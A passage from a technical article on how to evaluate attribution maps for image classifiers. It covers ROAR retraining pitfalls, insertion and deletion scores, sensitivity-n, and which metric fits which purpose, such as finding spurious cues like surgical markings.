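Retraining can also penalise a correct map. If the original network used only the left dog, a map that marks only that dog is correct, but the new network can learn to use the right dog instead. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because it measures what information the data contain, not what a particular model uses. They add that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class.

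Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a map can get a better ROAR score without containing any more information about the model. They smoothed finished maps with a Gaussian blur and retrained as usual. In 76 of 81 comparisons, the blurred maps lowered accuracy more on average than the originals. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same evidence, so the pixels left after scattered removal can fill in for the missing ones, but removing a solid block takes the neighbours too. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28.2% when the removed half was one random rectangle.

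### Which division suits which purpose?

Someone who wants the smallest adequate evidence needs only one copy, so insertion is a suitable test and the high score for the ranking a, c, b is justified. The reader just has to know that the dog left out may be as good evidence as the one shown.

An attribution map used to find an unwanted cue must show every copy of it. Zhou and Shah mention a skin cancer detector that relied on surgical markings instead of the skin. If a photograph contains two such marks and the map shows only one, a developer might erase that one, see the same prediction and wrongly conclude that the marks don't matter. The exact division of credit is unimportant here as long as both marks stand out.

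Insertion and deletion scores are poor guides to whether a map marks both copies. The ranking a, b, c puts both copies, a and b, at the top, yet c, a, b beats it on both scores, so no weighting of the two scores could put a, b, c first. A more direct check is to hide all the marked regions together and see whether the original network's confidence falls to the level it has when neither copy is visible.

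Equal shares suit accounting, where the credits must add up to the whole score and identical regions should receive the same amount. A test that uses only the ranking can't check either condition. *Sensitivity-n*, another metric in Gevaert and colleagues' comparison, uses the amounts. It hides random sets of n regions and correlates each set's total credit with the resulting fall in the score. For the equal division (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the correlation is 1 when the test hides one region at a time and −1 when it hides two. No fixed credits could match every fall exactly, because hiding one dog leaves the score unchanged, but hiding both lowers it by 0.6. Checking the sum and the equality directly is a better test for accounting.

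If the scores are combined, their weights decide which division of credit scores best. With insertion minus deletion, the order c, a, b scores best in the three-region example. If insertion counts more than twice as much as deletion, the order a, c, b scores best. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes this choice explicit with an adjustable balance between sufficiency and necessity, and finds that changing the balance can reveal different sets of important features. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so the conflict isn't only a flaw in the scores.

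Zhou and Shah point out that any attribution method comes first on a metric that measures how close a map is to that method's own map. They recommend testing whether explanations are useful in a real task. For the two surgical marks, such a test could measure how often developers who see the map erase both.
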